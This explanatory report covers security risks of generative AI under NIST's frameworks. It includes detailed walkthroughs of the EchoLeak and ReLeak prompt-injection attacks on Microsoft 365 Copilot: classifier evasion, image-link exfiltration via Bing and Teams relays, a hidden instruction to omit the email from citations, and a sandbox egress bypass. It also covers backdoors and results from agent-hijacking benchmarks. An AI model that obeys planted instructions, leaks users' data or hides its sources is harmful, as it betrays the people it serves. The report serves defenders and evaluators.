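# Information security of generative AI systems under NIST's "Secure and Resilient" characteristic

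## What "secure and resilient" means for a generative AI system

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or computer code in response to a request. Securing one means protecting it from people who try to steer it, copy it or extract the information it holds. Much of that work is ordinary computer security, such as passwords, network rules and software updates. The rest deals with problems that arise because these systems learn their behaviour from training data and take instructions in plain language. In this field, the developer is the organisation that trains and controls a model, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the model in its own product or work. A deployer faces both kinds of security problem even if another company did all the training.

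In the United States, the main reference texts come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. Its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), released in January 2023, divides the management of AI risk into four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) and lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, one of which is "secure and resilient". NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), better known as the Generative AI Profile, applies the framework to generative models through twelve risks and a long list of suggested actions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published as NIST AI 100-2 E2025, provides a common vocabulary for attacks and surveys the defences against them.

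### How a deployed system is put together

A text system is built around a language model, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes the probability of each possible next token. Software chooses one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, so the answer grows one token at a time. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model without the developer's help.

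Training produces the weights, and Vassilev and colleagues describe its typical stages. The developer first trains the model to predict the next token in a huge, low-quality body of internet text, then trains it on a much smaller set of ideal answers so that it responds like an assistant. Next, people compare alternative answers, and the developer trains a separate reward model to predict which ones they prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. These later stages curb harmful output, but abilities from the first stage can remain, and attackers try to draw them out.

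During ordinary use the weights stay fixed, but the context, meaning all the text the model receives for one response, changes from one request to the next. Vassilev and colleagues illustrate this with a financial assistant. In a standing text called the system instructions, the deployer tells the model that it is a financial assistant and should be concise. A user who has already received an answer about the net income of a company called ACME now asks about its operating cash flow. The deployer's software searches a database, finds two documents on ACME's results, and combines the system instructions, the earlier conversation, the two documents and the new question into one text. The model continues that text, and the continuation is the reply. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It lets a model answer from documents that were not in its training data.

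Many deployers also connect the model to tools, such as a web browser, a mailbox or a program that runs code. To use a tool, the model outputs the name of a function and the values to call it with. Software carries out the call, adds the result to the context and runs the model again, often many times. A model connected this way is an agent, and its output can have consequences without anyone reading it first.

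### One sequence for instructions and data

The model receives the deployer's instructions, the user's question and the two ACME documents as a single sequence of tokens, with nothing that enforces a boundary between them. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security weaknesses of language model applications to this lack of separation. They compare it with SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in database software, in which a program builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form. If the visitor typed a piece of command language, the database executes it. Programmers largely solved that problem by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. Deployers can't do the same with a language model, because it has no second input for the documents.

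Suppose somebody edits one of the ACME documents to include a sentence telling the assistant to do something else. The model may treat the sentence as a fact about the document, as the deployer wants, or it may follow the instruction. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, places malicious instructions in content that the model will later read. In direct prompt injection, which is simpler, the person using the system types the malicious instructions.

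Developers and deployers try to separate the parts by wrapping untrusted text in tags, adding warnings, and training models to rank system instructions above whatever comes later. But the tags and warnings are themselves tokens in the same sequence, and the ranking is a tendency the model learned from examples. It holds most of the time, but it is weaker than a rule that software enforces. Vassilev and colleagues concluded in March 2025 that existing measures did not give full protection, and they suggested that designers assume injection is possible wherever a model receives untrusted input.

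The shared sequence also makes system instructions hard to keep secret. Vassilev and colleagues report research in which a small fixed set of queries, some simply asking the model to repeat the whole conversation, recovered more than 60% of prompts for some model and dataset pairs. A deployer who puts a password or a confidential rule in the system instructions should expect some user to read it.

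### Secure, resilient, and the difference

Security engineers judge a system by three properties. Confidentiality means only people with permission can read the information it holds. Integrity means nobody can alter the information, or the way the system works, without permission. Availability means the system works when its users need it. The financial assistant loses confidentiality if a customer gets it to reveal another client's file. It loses integrity if a planted sentence makes it report a false cash flow. It loses availability if a planted sentence makes it do a long, pointless task before every answer, an attack researchers have demonstrated on real systems.

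NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the AI RMF chapter on the seven characteristics, builds on these properties. An AI system is secure if it can maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use. NIST adapts its definition of "resilient" from an international standard. A resilient system can withstand unexpected adverse events or unexpected changes in its environment or use, or it can keep its functions and structure despite change and "degrade safely and gracefully" when necessary. For example, if the document database goes down, a resilient financial assistant tells its users that it cannot reach the figures instead of making them up.

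NIST calls security and resilience "related but distinct". A resilient system can return to normal operation after an unexpected adverse event. Security includes resilience and adds the measures an organisation uses to avoid attacks, protect against them, respond to them and recover from them. The distinction is not very clean, since security contains resilience and both involve recovery, but it is still useful. A power failure tests resilience even though no attacker is involved, and the theft of a weights file is a serious security breach that may never interrupt the service.

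The same chapter lists common security concerns: adversarial examples (inputs that an attacker has altered so that a model misjudges them), data poisoning, and the removal of models, training data or other intellectual property through a system's endpoints. NIST wrote the list for AI systems of every kind, and it does not include prompt injection. The Profile, published eighteen months later and limited to generative models, describes both direct and indirect prompt injection.

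Security also competes with other aims. NIST warns that the seven characteristics usually involve trade-offs, and Vassilev and colleagues note that optimising a system to resist attacks may make it less accurate. For example, an assistant that ignored every retrieved document would be immune to sentences planted in them, but it couldn't use those documents to answer questions about ACME.

### The risk as the Profile defines it

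In the Profile, NIST divides "Information Security" into two parts. A generative model can help an attacker find vulnerabilities in other people's software or write code to exploit them, and it can also be attacked itself, because it adds new points of entry to whatever system contains it. Only the second part is discussed here. That part covers the availability of the system and the integrity and, "when applicable", the confidentiality of its code, training data and weights. The qualification makes sense because a developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer keep them secret, but still has an interest in preventing others from passing off altered copies.

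NIST assigns four trustworthiness characteristics to this risk: Privacy Enhanced, Safe, Secure and Resilient, and Valid and Reliable. These cover more than the name "information security" suggests. The ACME example helps explain why, since one planted sentence could expose a client's data or falsify a figure that somebody then trades on.

Models sometimes memorise parts of their training text, and people have extracted sensitive information from them. NIST places this leakage under "Data Privacy", a separate risk from Information Security, with the characteristics Accountable and Transparent, Privacy Enhanced, Safe, and Secure and Resilient. The two risks are easy to confuse because the definition of Information Security also mentions the confidentiality of training data. Stealing the training files from a server clearly falls under Information Security, while recovering a passage through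 the model's answers falls under Data Privacy.

NIST describes jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model produce output that its safeguards should prevent, under a separate heading, "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content", to which it assigns the characteristics "Safe" and "Secure and Resilient". Unvetted components from outside suppliers, including pre-trained models, come under "Value Chain and Component Integration". A deployer who reads only the Profile's "Information Security" section will therefore miss several of the attacks its security staff must handle, and can find more of them by searching for the characteristic "Secure and Resilient".

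The Profile is also limited by how NIST prepared it. The public working group behind it covered only governance, content provenance (records of where content comes from), testing before deployment, and incident disclosure, not engineering defences against attack. NIST says the suggested actions primarily address those four topics.

### Standing of the documents

All of this guidance is voluntary. Vassilev and colleagues state that their report sets no legal standard and lacks "the force or effect of law", so any legal duty must come from another source, such as a statute or a contract.

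President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed NIST to write the Profile. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but NIST did not withdraw the Profile. In June 2026 NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page still offered the July 2024 edition, with no successor, alongside a concept note for a new profile on critical infrastructure. The framework is under revision. According to the online edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The framework's passage on security and resilience mentions none of these, though a revision could go further than the plan requires.

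The attack taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, is the most recent of the three texts. In June 2025 NIST noted an error on one page of its index of attacks and left the correction to a future edition. No new edition had replaced the 2025 text by October 2026, when NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed it as a basis for its work. The overlays adapt selections of NIST's standard security controls to particular kinds of AI system.

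That title uses "Super Intelligence" because President Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". The term does not describe the systems' capability. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that it covers the same technologies as the existing statutory definition of AI, and that agencies need not revise earlier documents. This report uses "AI", as do the AI RMF, the Profile and the taxonomy.

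### Attacks by target and by access

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on generative systems partly by the attacker's goal. Three goals match the classical security properties: disrupting availability, violating integrity, and compromising privacy, which in their usage includes secrets about the model as well as about people. They add a fourth for generative systems, misuse enablement, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on the system's output. The classical properties do not capture this goal very well, because a jailbreak can succeed without leaking anyone's data or interrupting the service, and the attacker may be a paying customer.

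They also sort attacks by the access that the attacker needs, and for a deployer this is the more practical division.

Query access is the ability to send requests to the model. Everyone has query access to a public chatbot. Some interfaces return only text, while others also return token probabilities or let the user adjust how the model chooses tokens. More detailed responses give an attacker more information to exploit.

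Resource control means being able to change something the model will read while in use, such as a web page or a shared document. An attacker with this access doesn't need an account with the deployer and may never interact with the system directly. The victim of such an indirect attack is often the user, who in a direct attack would be the attacker.

An attacker has training data control if they can insert or modify some of the examples the model learns from. Publishers of large datasets often distribute lists of web addresses instead of the content itself, so an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and change what they serve. A developer can detect the change if the publisher also supplies cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that change whenever the content does.

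Model control is the ability to change a model's weights, which is possible when the developer publishes them or offers customers a fine-tuning service. An attacker can use it to remove a model's refusals, or to build in a hidden behaviour and offer the result to others as a useful free model.

The following table places the main attacks by this scheme and adds the Profile's risk for each.

| Attack | Target | Access the attacker needs | Risk in the Profile |
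|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The system's behaviour; text in the context | Query access | Information Security |
| Indirect prompt injection | The system's behaviour; the user's data and connected tools | Resource control | Information Security |
| Jailbreak | Output that safeguards should prevent | Query access | Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content |
| Training data extraction | Text memorised in training | Query access | Data Privacy |
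| Model extraction | The model's parameters or behaviour | Query access | Information Security |
| Data poisoning | The behaviour of the trained model | Training data control | Information Security |
| Weight theft | The file of weights | Entry to the systems that store it | Information Security |

Weight theft fits none of the four kinds of access because Vassilev and colleagues limit their taxonomy to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. Copying an unusually valuable file from a server does not exploit this and is conventional theft.

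Attackers differ in knowledge as well as access. An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate which changes to a prompt push the output in a chosen direction, working in private for as long as they like. Some prompts found this way also work on closed models that the attacker can only query. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore gives it only partial protection against jailbreaks.

This also affects how to read a defence's test results. Testers usually state an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach their goal. Vassilev and colleagues complain that new defences often look very powerful at first, then fail against attacks their designers did not foresee. They want researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. A low success rate against such attacks is much stronger evidence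 than a low rate against a fixed list of old prompts.

### What the deployer controls and what the developer controls

Under every arrangement, the deployer writes the system instructions, chooses which documents and web pages can enter the context, decides which tools the model can call and with what permissions, and determines what happens to the output. It can also log what users do and block those who attack the system. Vassilev and colleagues recommend treating the model as an untrusted component, which a deployer can do without access to the weights. If the financial assistant can read only the files of the client who is asking, no prompt will get it to reveal another client's file. Much else depends on who holds the model.

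With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and the deployer sends requests over the internet. Only the developer can choose and check the original training data, train the model to resist injection and jailbreaks, limit what the interface returns, and guard the weights against theft. The deployer depends on how well the developer does this. It can test the model from outside, ask the developer questions, or switch to another developer, but it cannot repair a weakness in the model. It also entrusts the developer with whatever it puts into the context.

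A deployer that fine-tunes a model, meaning that it trains the model further on its own examples, takes on some of a developer's responsibilities. It now has training data to protect from tampering, and any confidential record in that data may later appear in an answer. Existing problems can also survive fine-tuning. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors, hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger, persisted through further training by downstream users. The developer usually still stores and guards the resulting model's weights if the fine-tuning takes place on its service, but the deployer must do so if it fine-tunes the model on its own machines.

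With a self-hosted open model, the deployer downloads published weights and runs them itself. The data in the context can stay on its own premises, which is often why deployers choose this option. The deployer also becomes responsible for the server security, monitoring and any filtering of prompts and answers that a hosted service would have supplied. The published weights don't need to be kept secret, but their integrity matters a great deal, as does the secrecy of any version the deployer has fine-tuned on private data. A matching hash confirms that the file is the one its publisher released, but not that the model is free of backdoors. Vassilev and colleagues point out that organisations may be unable to audit weights as they can often audit open-source code.

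Deployers often compress an open model by storing its weights at lower precision, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Vassilev and colleagues report that attackers can prepare a model that appears harmless at full precision but becomes harmful once compressed, so deployers need to test the compressed version they will run.

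## Instructions hidden in e-mail: the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaws of 2025 and 2026

Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues published the first systematic study of indirect prompt injection, *Not What You've Signed Up For*, in 2023. Most earlier research had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues tried the indirect attack on the chat assistant in Microsoft's Bing, on code-completion tools, and on test applications they built. In one test, hidden text on a web page led the Bing assistant to try to find out the user's real name and pass it on through a link. In another, a test e-mail assistant read a malicious message and forwarded it to the user's contacts, whose assistants could then do the same. Greshake and colleagues compared processing retrieved text to running a stranger's code, because planted text could control what the application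 did and which tools it called.

Two years later, researchers found that the same kind of attack worked on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that companies connect to their staff's e-mail and files. Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak in June 2025. Cato Networks bought Aim Security that September, and the same team, renamed Cato AI Labs, disclosed three more flaws in December 2026 under the name ReLeak. All four flaws let an outsider steal a company's data by sending one of its employees an e-mail.

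### EchoLeak

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, stored files and Teams chats, and the organisation's SharePoint sites, then adds whatever looks relevant to the context. Only employees can use Copilot, but Ravia (2025) points out in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that anyone can e-mail an employee, so an outsider can put text where Copilot will find it. In the title, "zero-click" means that the victim doesn't have to open the message, follow a link or approve anything, and "exfiltration" means carrying data out of a system without permission.

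The attack began when the e-mail arrived. Microsoft screened incoming content with classifiers, models trained to recognise injected instructions before they reach the main model. Microsoft calls this kind of attack a cross-prompt injection attack, or XPIA. The researchers got past the classifiers by writing the e-mail as though its instructions were for the employee, with no mention of Copilot or AI. Business e-mail is full of requests, so a classifier strict enough to stop this message would also stop a lot of legitimate mail. Ravia adds that developers lack good collections of real injections for training such classifiers.

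The message then had to get into the context. Many retrieval systems convert each passage of text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for passages with similar meanings, and fetch the passages closest to the user's question. A short e-mail about one subject would match few questions, so the researchers wrote a long one that touched on many everyday office subjects. A question about any of them could then retrieve part of it. The researchers didn't know exactly how Copilot's retrieval worked, but in their tests it fetched the message for questions on various topics. "Zero-click" is a slight exaggeration, because the employee had to ask Copilot something, but the question could be an ordinary one.

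Once in the context, the planted text directed the model to pick out the most sensitive information there and put it in a web address. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation" (LLM stands for large language model), in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. File permissions did not help because Copilot was working on behalf of an employee who was entitled to read the data, and nothing stopped an outsider's e-mail from directing what Copilot did with it. Ravia compares this to a program with few permissions getting a more privileged program to fetch things for it.

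A web address can carry data out because the server that receives a request can record the whole address, including any text added to the end. Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, which uses punctuation marks to indicate headings, links and images. Microsoft filtered links to outside sites out of the answers, but the filter did not recognise every way of writing a link in Markdown. This let the researchers show the employee a link that would leak data if clicked. They then removed the need for a click by using an image, which browsers load automatically, because the filter had the same gap for images.

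The attack still had to get past another defence, the content security policy, which is a list, supplied with a web page, of the sites from which the browser may load material. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, so the browser blocked requests to it. However, the list included many Microsoft domains, and the researchers searched these for a service that would fetch an outside address on request. They found one in SharePoint, but it worked only if the employee first accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A similar service in Teams required no action from the employee. The browser sent its request to Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker's server and passed on the address with the data in it. The policy applied only to requests from the browser, so it didn't block the one from Teams.

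Finally, Copilot normally cites its sources, which might have exposed the malicious e-mail. The researchers included an instruction never to refer to the e-mail, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot did not cite it.

EchoLeak is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives it a critical severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent*. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers had been victims.

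Ravia's claim that this was the first zero-click vulnerability in a major AI application depends on a fairly narrow definition. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) lists fourteen earlier cases of data theft through prompt injection, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator in February 2025. One, in August 2024, involved Microsoft Copilot. Ravia answers that earlier attacks either needed the user to direct the assistant to the malicious content or could extract only very limited data. That difference is real, but Aim was also selling guardrails, which Ravia recommends at the end of the article.

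### Microsoft's defences between the two disclosures

It is harder to establish what Microsoft changed after EchoLeak. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports that the company introduced a content security policy in response. But Ravia reproduces the policy already in force in 2025 and shows how the researchers got around it. We can learn more about the newer defences from two attacks that Varonis, another security company, disclosed in the first half of 2026.

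The earlier of these, Reprompt, affected the personal version of Copilot but not business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The victim clicked a genuine Microsoft link with a prompt embedded in its address. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026), Copilot's safeguards against leaks applied only to the first request, so the attacker told Copilot to perform each action twice. Further instructions then came from the attacker's server, so nobody could tell from the original link what data the attacker was after.

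In June, *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) described an attack on the enterprise version that could steal e-mails, meeting details and one-time login codes. It also needed one click. According to an article on SoylentNews, the attack defeated two defences. Microsoft was by then converting Copilot's answers to plain text so that the browser would not load images in them, and it restricted the sites that Copilot could contact. However, the conversion happened only when an answer was complete, and the browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image. The request went to Bing, a permitted site, which the attackers used to relay the data.

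Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical, but its numerical score was only 6.5, which The Next Web attributes to the attack requiring a user to click. A company that ranked its security work by these scores alone would have put SearchLeak well below EchoLeak, even though an attacker who persuaded an employee to click could steal much the same kind of data.

### The three ReLeak flaws

In *ReLeak*, published on 3 December, Simonovich (2026) reported three zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The team used AI agents to generate and test malicious prompts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. As with EchoLeak, each attack began with an e-mail that Copilot processed while handling an ordinary request.

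Microsoft's injection defences were still in place, and they failed again. TechRadar quotes the Cato researchers as saying that Copilot refused a direct instruction but obeyed when the e-mail presented it as a routine business requirement for finishing the user's task. This is difficult for any defence that judges text by its wording, because real documents contain requirements that a useful assistant should take into account, such as a rule that every expense summary must include a project code.

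The three attacks differed in how the data got out. In one, Copilot put confidential information in the address of an image, and Bing passed it to the attacker's server when it fetched that address. TechRadar names Teams as the relay, but Infosecurity Magazine and Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* both say it was Bing. The weakness is the same as in EchoLeak's final step. The content security policy lets the browser contact Bing but does not control which servers Bing contacts.

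In another attack, which did not involve the browser, Copilot created a document containing a link with the stolen data in its address and saved it to the company's online storage. A Microsoft service that processes stored files in the background then visited the link. The researchers reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Punto Informatico notes that the data could leave after the conversation had ended, so an employee who noticed something odd and closed the chat might not have stopped the theft.

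The remaining attack used Copilot's code interpreter, a feature that lets it write and run programs. These programs run in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit the damage they can do. Microsoft's documentation said that the sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic. According to TechRadar, however, settings inside the sandbox routed traffic through an intermediary, and a program that ignored them could connect to the internet directly. An attacker who can influence the code can make it ignore such settings. A block outside the sandbox, which the program could not alter, would have been much stronger.

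Bing, Teams and the file-processing service were useful to the attackers because they all fetch web addresses as part of their normal work. Microsoft had good reasons to let Copilot's web page load material from Microsoft domains. SharePoint, for instance, holds customers' files and pictures. But a list of trusted domains shows only who runs a server. The arrangement is safe only if nothing on those domains will forward a request to an outside address, and Microsoft has a lot of services to check. SearchLeak had already exposed Bing as a relay in June, and the Cato team reported the flaws it had found to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August.

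The table gives the patch dates from Cato's disclosure timeline and the state of the public CVE records, both as Infosecurity Magazine reported them.

| How the data left | Identifier | Patched in 2026 | Public CVE record in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image address fetched by Bing | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November | Reserved, without details |
| Link in a generated document | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November | Reserved, without details |
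| Program run by the code interpreter | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September | Published, severity 8.6 (high) |

Infosecurity Magazine says Microsoft reacted promptly. Going by the dates, the Bing flaw stayed open for between 87 and 109 days after Microsoft learned of it. An attacker could have used any of the three attacks alone or combined them, although the researchers did not demonstrate all three together. Cato said it knew of no affected customers.

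The researchers, who work for a company that sells AI security products, concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Finding three flaws does not show how hard they were to find, and Copilot may have resisted far more attempts than in 2025. But the results show that an e-mail from a stranger could still direct what Copilot did with an employee's data, and that new features such as document creation and code execution had created more ways for the data to leak.

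### Three conditions for data theft

By Willison's test, a system is exposed to this kind of theft if it has access to private data, takes in content that an attacker could have written, and can send data to the outside world. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An attacker can plant instructions that make such a system collect the data and send it out, but the theft fails if any of the three conditions is missing.

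Copilot meets the first two conditions by design, since it reads an employee's files and also reads e-mail from strangers. The EchoLeak researchers showed that it also met the third, a way for data to leave, because the browser that displayed its answers could reach Teams, which could reach anywhere. When they started, Copilot could access only the organisation's own resources, and Microsoft had both a link filter and a content security policy to keep data from leaving. Somebody who assessed the product from its description might well have concluded that it met only the first two conditions.

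ReLeak makes the third condition look broader still. Two of the three routes did not depend on the browser. One relied on software that handled a file after Copilot had finished with it, and the other on a sandbox that was supposed to have no outside connection. A deployer applying Willison's test therefore has to check more than the list of tools the model can call. The deployer also has to follow every kind of output the system produces, whether an image, a document or a program, and find out whether anything will fetch an address contained in it.

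Suppliers usually try to remove the third condition, because an e-mail assistant that couldn't read private data or messages from outsiders would be of little use. Willison says that suppliers fixed almost all of the earlier cases promptly, usually by closing the route by which data left. This stops the particular attack, but the model can still follow planted instructions, so the next researcher to find a route can use the same weakness.

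Filters that try to catch the instructions themselves have a different problem, which is that some attacks get through. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to stop, say, 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security. If a filter had an independent 95% chance of stopping each message, an attacker who sent 20 messages would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>). Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better. The section on testing whether an AI agent can be hijacked covers measured success rates.

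The test covers only data theft. Suppose a planted e-mail makes an assistant give an employee the wrong bank details for a supplier, and the employee pays the attacker. No confidential data has left the company, and the assistant has contacted nobody. The attack needed only the second condition, so removing the third would not have prevented the loss.

### Why prompt injection may never be fully fixed

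Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 after SQL injection, which he says "has the same underlying problem", the mixing of trusted and untrusted text. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, once suggested that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). In December 2025 the NCSC warned against the comparison.

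ADS's *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches* (2025) summarises the NCSC's argument that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection was. Separating commands from the text website visitors enter largely solved SQL injection, but there is no equivalent separation inside a language model.

NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* calls these models "inherently confusable" and recommends managing the risk through design and operation. It tells designers to limit what the system can do, relying mainly on deterministic safeguards, which are software rules that always behave the same way. It also advises them to estimate the danger of giving a model a tool by considering the worst an attacker could do with direct access to that tool. For Copilot in 2026, this would mean an outsider who could read an employee's mail and files,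 create documents and run code.

Willison and the NCSC disagree less than it may seem. He says the two flaws have the same cause, which can be true even if, as the NCSC says, they don't have the same fix. He also agrees that nobody knows how to prevent prompt injection with complete reliability. Designs such as CaMeL, which a later section examines, challenge the word "never" more seriously because they enforce the separation outside the model. If such a design works, planted text may still confuse the model but can't trigger a harmful action. The NCSC itself points designers to this research, so it seems more pessimistic about the models than about the systems people build around them.

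The Copilot cases also suggest a caution about the NCSC's advice. The link filter, the content security policy and the sandbox were all ordinary software safeguards, and all of them failed because of gaps their designers had missed. Such gaps are at least specific. Once Microsoft knows that its filter misses a certain way of writing links, it can correct the filter and test the correction, whereas a classifier that has learned to catch one malicious e-mail may miss the next if the wording changes. The NCSC's advice is still sound, but a deployer who follows it should have somebody try to get around the safeguards.

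### Evidence of criminal use

The publicly known attacks of this kind on Copilot have come from researchers, but others could have gone unnoticed because they are hard for a victim to detect. The e-mail looks like business correspondence, Copilot may leave it out of its sources, and the browser's request goes to a Microsoft domain. Microsoft runs the servers, so it can look for past attacks much more effectively than its customers can. Its assurance about EchoLeak is therefore stronger evidence than Cato's statement that it knew of no customers affected by ReLeak.

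Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools to use this method against AI agents. The report does not establish that anyone has stolen data from a company in this way. Still, a deployer planning for the next few years should expect attackers to try, because the researchers have published their general methods and sending an e-mail costs almost nothing.

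### What a customer could configure and what only Microsoft could repair

Ravia says that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting or change in user behaviour could have stopped EchoLeak. The classifiers, the link filter, the content security policy and the Teams service all belonged to Microsoft. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, which reproduces Microsoft's entry for the flaw, carries the tag "exclusively-hosted-service", meaning that the affected software runs only on the supplier's servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft likewise states in its advisory on CVE-2026-24301, a separate Copilot flaw, that customers need take no action. Customers also could not have repaired the ReLeak flaws, which were in Bing's handling of image addresses, the background file service and the sandbox.

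Customers do control how much there is to steal. Copilot can read only what the employee can read, but employees can often read more than anyone intended. People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* mentions outdated sharing settings, public links and excessive group permissions as common reasons. If a company once shared a folder of salary records with all its staff and then forgot about it, an attack on any employee could reach those records. Correcting the folder's permissions would protect them from most such attacks, but not from an attack on a finance director who needs them for her job. It also would not protect employees' own mailboxes.

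Customers can also attach confidentiality labels to documents and set rules for how Copilot treats them, but this helps only as long as Copilot applies the rules. Microsoft has acknowledged a fault that let Copilot summarise e-mails labelled confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders despite such rules. The company says it has fixed the fault.

Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells security for AI agents, compares keeping sensitive data away from agents to Whac-a-Mole. He advises companies to assume that an agent will find the data and to focus on detecting misuse and responding quickly. This advice suits his business, but it is reasonable where a customer can see what the agent does. With EchoLeak, the customer would have had to spot one image request to Teams among many legitimate ones. Restricting permissions is a more dependable first step, because it limits the loss even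 when nobody notices the attack.

A deployer that builds its own assistant can fix a flaw like EchoLeak without waiting for a supplier, but it has to find the flaw first. If the financial assistant from the previous section displays its answers on a web page, for example, the deployer decides whether that page can load images from elsewhere and whether the assistant can create files or run code. Willison warns that once users start combining tools from different sources, the suppliers can no longer protect them, since each supplier sees only its own tool. One may supply access to a mailbox and another a way to open web pages, and only the person who connected them can see that the combination meets all three conditions.

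## Testing whether an AI agent can be hijacked

A deployer choosing a model also needs to know how often such attacks work, which the researchers who attacked Copilot did not measure. In January 2025 NIST's AI institute, then called the US AI Safety Institute and now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published tests of agent hijacking, its term for indirect prompt injection against an agent. The success rate varied enormously with how it was measured.

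### The AgentDojo test environment

CAISI built its tests on AgentDojo, a free test environment created mostly by researchers at ETH Zurich. It simulates four settings: an office with e-mail, calendar and files, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Each has invented data and a set of tools the agent can call.

Every test combines two tasks. The user task is what the agent's user wants, such as paying the bill in a certain file. The injection task is what the attacker wants, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The tester hides the attacker's instruction in data that the agent has to read for the user task, then runs the agent. The bank has 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks, which makes 144 pairs. All four settings together have 97 user tasks and 629 pairs. The collection has since grown, and *Assessing Automated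 Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 pairs.

A short program then inspects the simulated bank or mailbox to check whether the attacker achieved their goal. Debenedetti and colleagues used a program instead of a second language model because an injection strong enough to hijack the agent might also hijack the model judging it.

AgentDojo reports three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of pairs of user task and attacker goal in which the agent completes the user task without doing anything the attacker wanted. The targeted attack success rate is the share of these pairs in which the attacker's goal is met. The first two figures matter because an agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero.

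In 2024 the models completed fewer than 66% of user tasks even without an attack. Attacks on the best agents succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases, and adding a separate attack detector reduced this to 8%. More capable models tended to be easier to hijack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weaker models often tried to follow the injected instructions but failed to carry them out, so a low attack success rate can reflect a model's limited ability.

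### New attacks on the same model

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* tested agents running the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. AgentDojo's existing results ranked it among the best models at resisting hijacking. The model is now old and its scores are a poor guide to current models, but the way they changed is still instructive.

The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then organised a red-teaming exercise with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), attacking the system to find its weaknesses. The team wrote new attacks for this model using a random selection of the office user tasks, then tested them on office tasks it had held back, so that an attack could not score well just by suiting the tasks used to develop it. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time against the same model.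 The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although the team had developed them using only office tasks.

CAISI also added three kinds of injection task with worse consequences: downloading and running a program from an untrusted address, sending all of the user's cloud files to a stranger, and e-mailing a personalised phishing link to everyone the user is due to meet. The agent frequently complied with all three. CAISI released its extended test environment as NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect*.

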